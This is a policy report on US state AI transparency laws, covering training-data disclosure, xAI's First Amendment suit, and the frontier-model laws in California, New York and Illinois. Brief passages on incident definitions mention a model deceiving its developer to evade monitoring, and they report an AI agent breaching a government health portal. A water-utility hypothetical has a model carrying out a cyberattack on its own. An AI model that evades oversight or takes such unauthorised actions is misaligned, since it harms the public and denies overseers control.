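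Evaluators assessing a model's hazards also need to know whether it learned from dangerous material, such as detailed laboratory protocols for working with pathogens, and whether its training data included the questions in a safety test. If the questions were included, a good or bad score may reflect memory more than ability. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises a court brief in which AI researchers, CAIDP and another nonprofit raised this problem, called benchmark contamination. The required disclosure about data processing comes closest to providing the information evaluators need. A developer that filtered out hazardous biology papers would have to disclose that it had filtered the data and why, although it could do so in a sentence. An evaluator would need to search the data itself to check whether the filter worked.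 Confidential access would suit that purpose better than a public web page, which might also direct malicious users to the material.

A high-level summary is more useful for answering questions about known datasets. Researchers have found child sexual abuse material in some training datasets, and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2026), a New York privacy and civil rights group, lists preventing the exploitation of children among the reasons for AB 2013. If a developer names a dataset in which others have found this material, outsiders can ask what the developer did about it.

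### New York's bill

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, who also sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced New York's AI Training Data Transparency Act (A 6578/S 6955) in March 2025. Miller (2025) reported in *AI transparency bill advances in New York legislature* that the bill would require developers to describe their training data and disclose who owns it, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information.

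The original version of the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S6955* (2025) went further than California's law in one respect, with a separate section on employee data used to train generative AI, which would have interested unions. The final version has three sections instead of four, so that one may have been removed. The Senate's summary of the final version also uses California's phrase, "a high-level summary of the datasets". The bill is therefore unlikely to give an artist or a bias researcher much more than California's law does.

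The Assembly passed the bill in June 2025, but it died in the Senate that session year. After two rounds of amendments, the Assembly passed it again on 5 May 2026, and the Senate passed it on 4 June. City & State (2026) reported its passage alongside bills on children's use of chatbots.

It is unclear whether Governor Kathy Hochul has signed or vetoed the training data act. FastDemocracy's *A 6578* lists no action after the Senate returned the bill to the Assembly on 4 June. Clark's *Full list* (2026) reports that by 23 November she had signed 40 bills and vetoed 21 in her latest batch, but no news report seems to identify the act among them.

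One of those vetoes is a bad sign for supporters of the training data bill. Hochul rejected a bill, passed almost unanimously, that would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. Trade groups that represent OpenAI and Meta had warned of constitutional problems, and Hochul gave a similar reason for her veto (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Her main complaint, though, was that the warnings would have applied even to artistic content that nobody expects to be factual. She could still sign the training data bill without contradicting herself, because a description of training data on a company's website does not interfere with artistic content.

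### AB 412 and the individual work

California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 412 in February 2025 to give copyright holders the detail that AB 2013 leaves out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, objected that the early version would require developers to work out which of their training materials were under copyright, which it called impossible. It also argued that the resulting "reading lists" would mainly be used to bring new lawsuits. In July 2025, Bauer-Kahan cancelled the bill's first Senate hearing and held the bill over to 2026.

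She then changed the bill so that the copyright owner has to start the process. Under the June 2026 version, a developer would have had to provide a request form on its website. An illustrator who had registered 40 drawings with the US Copyright Office, for example, would have sent the developer the registration numbers and proof of her identity. The developer would then have had 30 days to search its training datasets and other records for those drawings, including cropped or resized copies, and to send her a list of what it found. The illustrator could have made one such request per model each quarter.

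If the developer failed to answer, the illustrator could sue for her actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and each day of delay was a separate violation. An answer 20 days late could cost the developer $20,000, and the same delay for 500 artists could cost $10 million. In June, Bauer-Kahan agreed to give developers 30 days' notice to correct the problem before anyone could sue.

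The bill's sponsors were the Concept Art Association, the National Association of Voice Actors and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's list of supporters also included the Writers Guild of America West, the state labour federation, TechEquity Action and more than 23,000 individuals. None of the main catastrophic-risk groups was on it, which is understandable because a list of one artist's drawings is little help in judging whether a model is dangerous.

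The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Engine Advocacy, which lobbies for start-ups. They also included EFF, Creative Commons, Public Knowledge and Library Futures, which care about public access to information and often disagree with large technology companies. EFF argued in its *Oppose letter on A.B. 412* (2026) that the cost of compliance would entrench the biggest developers.

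Some of these objections fit the early version of the bill better than the final one. A coalition of opponents warned that anyone who posts a comment online owns a copyright and could sue. But the final bill covered only works registered, preregistered or indexed with the Copyright Office and certain old sound recordings. The developer no longer had to decide what was under copyright, because the owner supplied the registration number. A start-up that adapted someone else's model would have had to search only the records it kept itself.

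The cost of searching is a more serious problem, because finding altered copies of songs, photographs and paragraphs in a web-scale dataset takes engineering work, and a large company can spread that cost over far more revenue. The bill exempted models trained only on free public datasets or on licensed, owned or uncopyrighted material, but many start-ups would not qualify. Opponents also feared that the answers would expose proprietary information. That risk seems smaller than with a full list of sources, since each owner would learn only about her own works. But a large publisher with many registrations could still learn a lot.

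Opponents also argued that the bill was unnecessary. EFF pointed to more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States and saw no significant barrier to bringing another. The committee's staff replied that a lawsuit is "simply out of the question for many artists", which is surely true for a freelance illustrator. The staff answered the argument that training is fair use by saying that courts had ruled on the question in only three cases. Judges found training to be fair use in *Bartz* and in a case against Meta. In the third, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the judge ruled against a start-up that had used legal summaries to build a competing research tool. The outcome depends heavily on the facts, so an artist cannot assess her chances without knowing some of them.

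It was also uncertain whether a state could pass such a law. The federal Copyright Act displaces state laws that create equivalent rights, a form of *preemption*. The committee thought AB 412 would probably survive that rule because it gave artists no power to stop training or demand payment. It was less sure about the argument that the bill would obstruct the purposes of federal copyright law, because the region's federal appeals court has no clear test for such obstruction.

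AB 412 passed the Assembly by 45 to 16 in May 2025 and two Senate policy committees by 6 to 2 and 12 to 0 in June 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file on 3 August and held it there on 13 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. This ended the bill, although the Judiciary Committee's analysis had marked it as having no fiscal effect. Because the two-year session is over, its supporters would need a new bill.

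### xAI's suit and the law of compelled speech

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. (Its challenge to Colorado's law on automated decisions is a separate case.) The company makes three claims:

- AB 2013 compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.
- Disclosure would destroy the value of its trade secrets, and so amount to taking its property without compensation. The datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", it argued in the complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes.
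- The law is unconstitutionally vague, because it does not make clear which datasets it covers or how much detail a developer must provide.

The compelled speech claim matters most to other AI laws. When a state makes a company publish information, it regulates the company's speech, and the company's chances in court depend largely on which of three tests the judge applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe them as follows:

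| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| *Central Hudson* (intermediate) | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without being more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* (lenient) | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

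For a long time, companies that had to disclose facts about their products could expect courts to apply *Zauderer*, a lenient test that most laws survive, rather than strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive. That has been less certain since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law on notices in crisis pregnancy centres, because companies can argue that even a factual disclosure concerns a controversial subject.

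The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has upheld some disclosure requirements and blocked others. In 2019 it upheld a city's requirement that shops warn customers about carrying mobile phones in their pockets. In 2024 it blocked a state law that made social media companies report on how they handle hate speech and misinformation, though the judges suggested that a state could make companies disclose their existing moderation policies. In another case it blocked a requirement that companies report on the risks their online products pose to children, because it would have forced them to give opinions on what is harmful.

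Sokhansanj and Arnold conclude that legislators should ask for facts instead of judgements. In their view, a law is fairly safe if it requires a company to disclose when it collected its data, but not if it requires the company to assess the data for possible bias. This is awkward for fairness advocates, who often want the bias assessment most.

In its challenge to AB 2013, California's training data disclosure law, xAI argued that the law was really about rooting out certain kinds of bias, and quoted a legislative analysis as evidence. Judge Jesus Bernal rejected the argument because the quoted words about bias came from a supporter's testimony, and nothing in the law requires developers to report on bias. If the law had included such a requirement, it would have been harder for California to defend.

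Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare AI products. He was also inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he did not apply *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has used that test only for misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, he found it too early to tell whether AB 2013 requires more disclosure than necessary. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces part of the order, in which he noted that consumers' curiosity alone generally does not justify such a law. xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, but it needed to show that it was likely to win to get a preliminary injunction.

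The property claim did worse. xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish qualified as a trade secret, but Bernal found that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He also thought the law was probably not too vague.

On appeal, xAI argues that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. California answers that the company has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal, and S.T.O.P. adds that xAI has already published its summary without apparent harm. The published statements contain little detail, which helps California. If the state demanded enough detail to satisfy artists or bias researchers, xAI could argue more convincingly that the law exposes trade secrets and requires more than necessary.

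The appeal has also brought the two groups of advocates together. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, led a brief by 28 scholars and organisations supporting California. Its signatories include S.T.O.P., the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on AI safety policy. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the signatories fear that a broad ruling for xAI would also endanger California's and New York's laws on frontier models, though LASST's lawyer thinks California is more likely to win. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, also sided with the state, arguing in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products.

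The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. The judges are deciding only whether to block enforcement against xAI for now, so the company's constitutional claims will still be open when the case returns to Bernal.

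## What must developers of the most powerful models disclose?

California's training data law applies to start-ups as well as large companies. The laws that catastrophic-risk advocates have won in California, New York and Illinois apply to far fewer companies. They cover only those that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the heaviest duties fall only on those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. All three laws descend from a California bill that would have required much more than disclosure.

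### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have made developers responsible for the safety of their models. Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

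The general standard was reasonable care, which Colorado's 2024 act also applied to discrimination. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court would have considered how the developer's protocol compared with its competitors' and whether the developer had followed it. The attorney general could have sought damages and court orders. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty would have been at least about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

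After his veto, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 put the report's recommendations into law that September. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

A comparison with AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, confirms this. The law dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the annual independent audits and the claims for damages. It also dropped the requirements that senior executives sign a yearly statement of compliance and that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model.

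SB 53 kept the published safety document, incident reports and whistleblower protections, though it narrowed the last two. It added requirements that developers publish a report with each new frontier model and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also added a requirement that large developers regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This matters because a company may run its most capable model in-house for months before anyone else can use it.

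SB 53 does slightly more than require disclosure, though supporters often describe it as a pure transparency law. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million if it doesn't. However, the company decides what the framework promises, and can change it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A commitment to "consider appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a commitment to test every release for help with biological weapons. The risk of embarrassment in front of researchers and competitors encourages more specific promises, and probably influences companies more than the fine, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

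### Three laws with nearly the same text

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She negotiated a chapter amendment that replaced much of the act with California's language. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's earlier summary, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), listed an annual independent audit among the act's requirements, but the amended text does not require one.

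Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, which also borrows most of its wording from California but restores the audits. The table compares SB 53 with the final RAISE Act, contained in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
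|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later training | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish how they approach ten subjects, and review it yearly | Same subjects, described "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
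| Report at release | Every frontier developer gives basic facts; large ones add summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
| Risks from internal use | Large developers send the state a summary every three months, or on another schedule they choose | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours |
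| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with major owners | Every year, with major owners |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audits a year later |

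The ten subjects in the framework include how the company sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. None of the laws sets a minimum standard for any of these subjects. For example, a company could lawfully state that it uses no outside assessors.

These three laws share their main definitions almost word for word, so a developer can write one framework for all of them. The wider set of bills is less consistent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that states disagree on key definitions and on scope.

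The most important difference between the New York and California laws may be that New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, though this has had no effect yet. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency, and could, for instance, require more information after an incident. California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services no such general power, so any new duty in California needs a new bill.

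New York and Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered. The list is useful because companies decide for themselves whether they are covered, as employers do under New York City's law on hiring software. An AI company missing from a short public list is much easier to notice and ask about than a missing hiring audit, although the list will not show which of a company's models count as frontier models.

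For whistleblowers, Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says these requirements go beyond California's. California's version is in some ways stronger. For example, once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Both states limit these special protections to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on general whistleblower law, whereas SB 1047 would have protected all employees and many contractors.

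All three laws also require frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less to publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but the main civil penalties apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a very capable model, fail to disclose an accident and face no fine under these provisions.

### What outsiders can check in California

SB 53 is based on an idea from the governor's expert group, "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) defend the approach as a way to learn about risks before legislating further. They also list basic matters that California has yet to settle more than a year after passing the law, including which companies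 it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

The report's contributors have inside knowledge of the subject, but not all of them are detached from it. Since working on the report, one has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI.

SB 53 gives the state few means to carry out the "verify" half of the formula. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the summaries on internal use, but the law gives it no express power to inspect a company or to demand the unredacted framework, which SB 1047 would have opened to the attorney general on request. Companies may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what they removed and why, as far as those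 concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general could presumably obtain the full text in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one, which would most likely come from a whistleblower.

Readers can check some of a company's release report. They can ask any outside evaluator it names, but they have to take the company's word that a model gives little help with biological weapons, because SB 53 requires only a summary of the assessment and its results. There are no official figures on incidents yet. California's first annual report on them is due from 1 January 2027.

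A voluntary exercise gives an idea of how much redaction can hide. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

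SB 53 did not require this assessment, so the redactions were not made under that law. But the reason Anthropic gave is close to a trade-secret claim, which SB 53 allows as a reason for redaction. Readers also got more than the legal minimum, because an outside group had seen the hidden evidence and could say whether the conclusions depended on it. SB 53 lets a company redact its own framework without anyone outside the company having seen the original.

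Some voluntary disclosures also go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that the company's Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Under SB 53, developers send the state a confidential summary of the risks from this kind of internal use, and the public may never see it. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. It can stop publishing such estimates or end the evaluators' access at any time.

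### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's section on frameworks and reports. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

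The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can insist that the auditor read the material on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report then covers:

- whether the company has substantially complied, and any material deviations with the reasons for them
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
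- the method, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Suppose a company's framework commits it to finish testing for cyberattack abilities before every release, and the company releases four models in a year. The auditor compares the dates and finds that the tests on one model ended five days after its release. This is a material deviation. Once it is public, the attorney general has evidence that the company broke its own framework, and a first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Without an auditor, probably only employees would know that the tests finished late.

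If the tests were too easy to reveal anything, the audit might not mention that flaw. The law requires the auditor to assess whether the developer complied with its own framework, and a weak framework is easy to comply with. The audit also does not directly cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of the law.

Companies will choose and pay their own auditors, as they do for financial audits, but California's SB 1047 had more protection against lenient auditors. The state would have written regulations for the audits and could have penalised auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the rules. Illinois refers instead to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from accounting, where such standards have existed for decades. For frontier models, auditors and companies will have to develop much of the practice by 2028.

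Illinois officials may not see much more than the public does. SB 315 gives them access on request to the auditor's report "with redactions", while SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full version. SB 315 also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some. It is unclear how officials would get one if a company refused.

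### An intrusion into a water utility

The incident rules are harder to apply than they look. Suppose an intruder uses a frontier model to break into a city water utility's control system and alters the chemical treatment, and 60 people become seriously ill. The developer finds the evidence in its logs at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, when all three laws are in force.

The developer first has to decide whether this is a *critical safety incident*. The laws recognise four kinds:

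- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

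Only the second could apply to an ordinary customer who misuses the model. But a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If the intruder directed the attack step by step and the model supplied the code, the developer probably has nothing to report in any of the three states, even if the attack put 60 people in hospital. If the intruder named the target and left the model to work overnight, the developer must report. For attacks on critical infrastructure, SB 1047 covered both a model that gave precise instructions and one that carried out the attack itself, although its threshold was mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

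The number of victims also matters, because the definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage. If an attack made 12 people ill and caused $40 million of damage, a developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialised. An official could reply that the attack might easily have hurt thousands, and the texts do not make clear which reading is correct.

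Assume that the model acted alone and that 60 people are ill. The deadlines are then:

- **Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m.** If the developer has discovered an imminent risk of death or serious injury, perhaps because the water is still unsafe, it must have told an appropriate authority, such as the police. All three states require this.
- **Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m.** The developer must have reported to New York's Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The 72 hours run from the point at which it had enough facts for a reasonable belief that a critical incident had occurred, which may be later than its first look at the logs.
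- **Tuesday 16 March.** The report to California's Office of Emergency Services is due.

New York's act applies to models that operate even partly in the state, so a company that sells its model nationwide would have to meet the 72-hour deadline wherever the utility was. Once the company has written that report, it has little reason to delay sending it to California. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California's window as considerably longer than the others, but in practice companies may report to all three states by the shorter deadlines.

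The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description of it. The utility has no duty under these laws, but it or any member of the public may also submit a report.

The people who drank the water cannot obtain the developer's report, because all three states exempt it from their public-records laws. They may eventually find the incident in a state's annual report, where the information is anonymised and aggregated. New York's first annual report is due from 1 January 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. If only one or two incidents occur in a year, the state will have trouble writing anything useful without identifying the company.

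Real incidents have been smaller than this one, and the definitions would probably not cover them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. Nobody has reported 50 injuries or a billion dollars of damage, so the breach would have counted only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. SB 1047's wider definition included events that merely increased the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

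European law has a similar problem. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI has not disclosed whether it reported the Australian breach to the EU's AI Office, and it did not report another May incident involving the software repository RubyGems. The institute blames this partly on uncertainty about what companies have to report. Singer and colleagues likewise want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Near misses are the obvious place to start, because reports of catastrophes come too late to prevent them.

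### Capable models below the threshold

A more basic problem is that the laws may not apply to many of the most capable models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

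Whether those models escape depends on what one counts. All three laws add up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes.) For example:

- A developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so this is not a frontier model.
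- Six months later the developer adds another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26, and the updated model is a frontier model.
- A large model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations writes most of the training data for a smaller one, which needs only 4 × 10^25. The smaller model is probably not a frontier model, because the laws do not mention the computation behind the data.

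Anthropic's figure seems to count the same computation as the laws do. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the company's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the original run. It also quotes Anthropic as writing that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. So unless Anthropic left out computation from earlier models that the newer ones build on, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models in California, and will not be in New York or Illinois. A commenter on the post pointed out that the largest may still exceed the threshold.

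Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but most of the duties apply only to models above it. For a smaller model, the company need not publish a release report, apply its framework or report incidents, though California and Illinois encourage developers to report them. The whistleblower chapter of California's SB 53 covers dangers from any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), so it also protects a safety employee at a frontier developer who reports dangers from a smaller model. Illinois copied the chapter but defined catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models only, so its version doesn't protect those reports.

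A company can still promise in its framework to treat all its models alike, and Anthropic might, given its record of voluntary disclosure. That promise might be enforceable, because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. But a company that wanted to reduce its legal exposure could limit its framework to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The threshold was a reasonable choice when legislators first used it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the original training run once used 90–99% of all training computation, and that adding computation to that run reliably produced a more capable model. Developers now also get large gains from reinforcement learning and from data written by other models, and rules based on computation often omit some of that work. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better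 algorithms, which let a developer build a stronger model with the same amount of computation or less.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which models are above the threshold. No law requires a developer to publish the number of operations, and Kaplan reports that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Anyone who relied on those estimates could have wrongly concluded that SB 53 covered certain models.

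Legislators could lower the training-compute threshold, but the rules would then cover many more models, some of them unremarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that at least 103 models will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028.

A law could instead measure what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies pace their work partly by *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training run. Kaplan shares the aim and published Anthropic's figures, but notes that the measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning. As a legal threshold, it would therefore miss some of the same progress that the count of operations misses.

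It might be simpler to drop the test for individual models and require reports on every new general-purpose model from companies with revenue above $500 million. Officials can check revenue far more easily than computation. However, rich companies would have to file reports on some weak models, and the law would still need a separate rule for start-ups with strong models.

California has a slow procedure for reconsidering the definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The legislature would then have to pass a bill to change them. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have revised the threshold by regulation every year.

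## What happened in California, where all three kinds of bill met?

Since 2024, California's legislature has considered frontier, discrimination and training data bills at the same time. The frontier bills have done better than the discrimination bills. Governor Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's frontier bill SB 1047 but signed Wiener's SB 53 a year later. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has tried since 2023 to pass a general law on automated decisions, but no version has reached the governor.

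| Bill | Subject | Author | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Frontier models | Wiener | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| AB 2930 | Discrimination by automated systems | Bauer-Kahan | Withdrawn by its author, August 2024 |
| AB 2013 | Training data | Irwin | Signed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Frontier models | Wiener | Signed, September 2025 |
| SB 7 | Automated decisions about workers | McNerney | Vetoed, October 2025 |
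| AB 1018 | Automated decisions in general | Bauer-Kahan | Held over in September 2025, died in August 2026 |
| AB 412 | Copyright holders' requests about training data | Bauer-Kahan | Died in committee, August 2026 |
| Two audit bills | Voluntary independent review of AI | Bauer-Kahan, McNerney | Signed, by mid-September 2026 |
| SB 947 | Firing and discipline by software | McNerney | Signed, September 2026 |

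### Two failures in 2024

More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, members of Congress and the mayor of San Francisco. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, thought that venture capitalists had mobilised a network of AI companies. After Wiener amended the bill in response to industry feedback, however, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

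The legislature passed SB 1047 anyway. The bill imposed duties only on developers of the most expensive models, so a Central Valley legislator could probably vote for it without hearing complaints from the local hospital or county government.

Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 would have made companies test automated decision systems for discrimination and notify the people affected. Senators narrowed it to cover only employment, and she withdrew it in the session's final hours. Another Assembly member, Josh Lowenthal, shelved a bill on social media's harms to children after the Senate amended it in ways that closely followed Meta's recommendations. He told Pluribus News that opponents had deliberately targeted the Senate's appropriations process, where the technology lobby was confident in its relationships.

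Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, the day after he signed AB 2013. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public a false sense of security if smaller models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. Discrimination bills such as AB 2930 do, because they cover software according to the decisions it affects. But AB 2930 had died a month before the veto, so Newsom never had to decide whether to sign it.

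### What AB 1018 would have required

Bauer-Kahan tried again in February 2025 with AB 1018, sponsored by SEIU California and the advocacy arm of TechEquity. It covered decisions about jobs, education, housing, health care, credit, insurance, government benefits and, at first, criminal justice. It applied to public agencies as well as companies.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) describes the version that reached the Senate floor that September. Developers would have had to assess each system every year, and new systems before release, including for differences in how they affected protected groups. They would have had to give customers a summary of the results, and could have advertised only performance that the latest assessment supported. If the attorney general demanded the full assessment, the developer would have had 30 days to provide it. Independent audits would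 have begun in 2030, and a developer that missed an audit deadline would have had to stop offering the system.

Deployers had to tell people, both before and after a decision, about the use of such a system, let them correct wrong personal information and let them appeal. Courts could impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

This went further than Colorado's 2024 act, which left the testing to companies. The original bill was even stricter: it gave people a right to opt out of automated decisions and required audits for deployers whose systems affected more than 6,000 people over three years. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wanted to remove the opt-out, the notices, the appeals and the outside audits, according to an April 2025 committee analysis in CalMatters' *AB 1018*. The coalition said it could accept companies assessing their own systems, and pointed out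 that many already did. By September, the bill no longer included the right to opt out.

### The cost to public agencies

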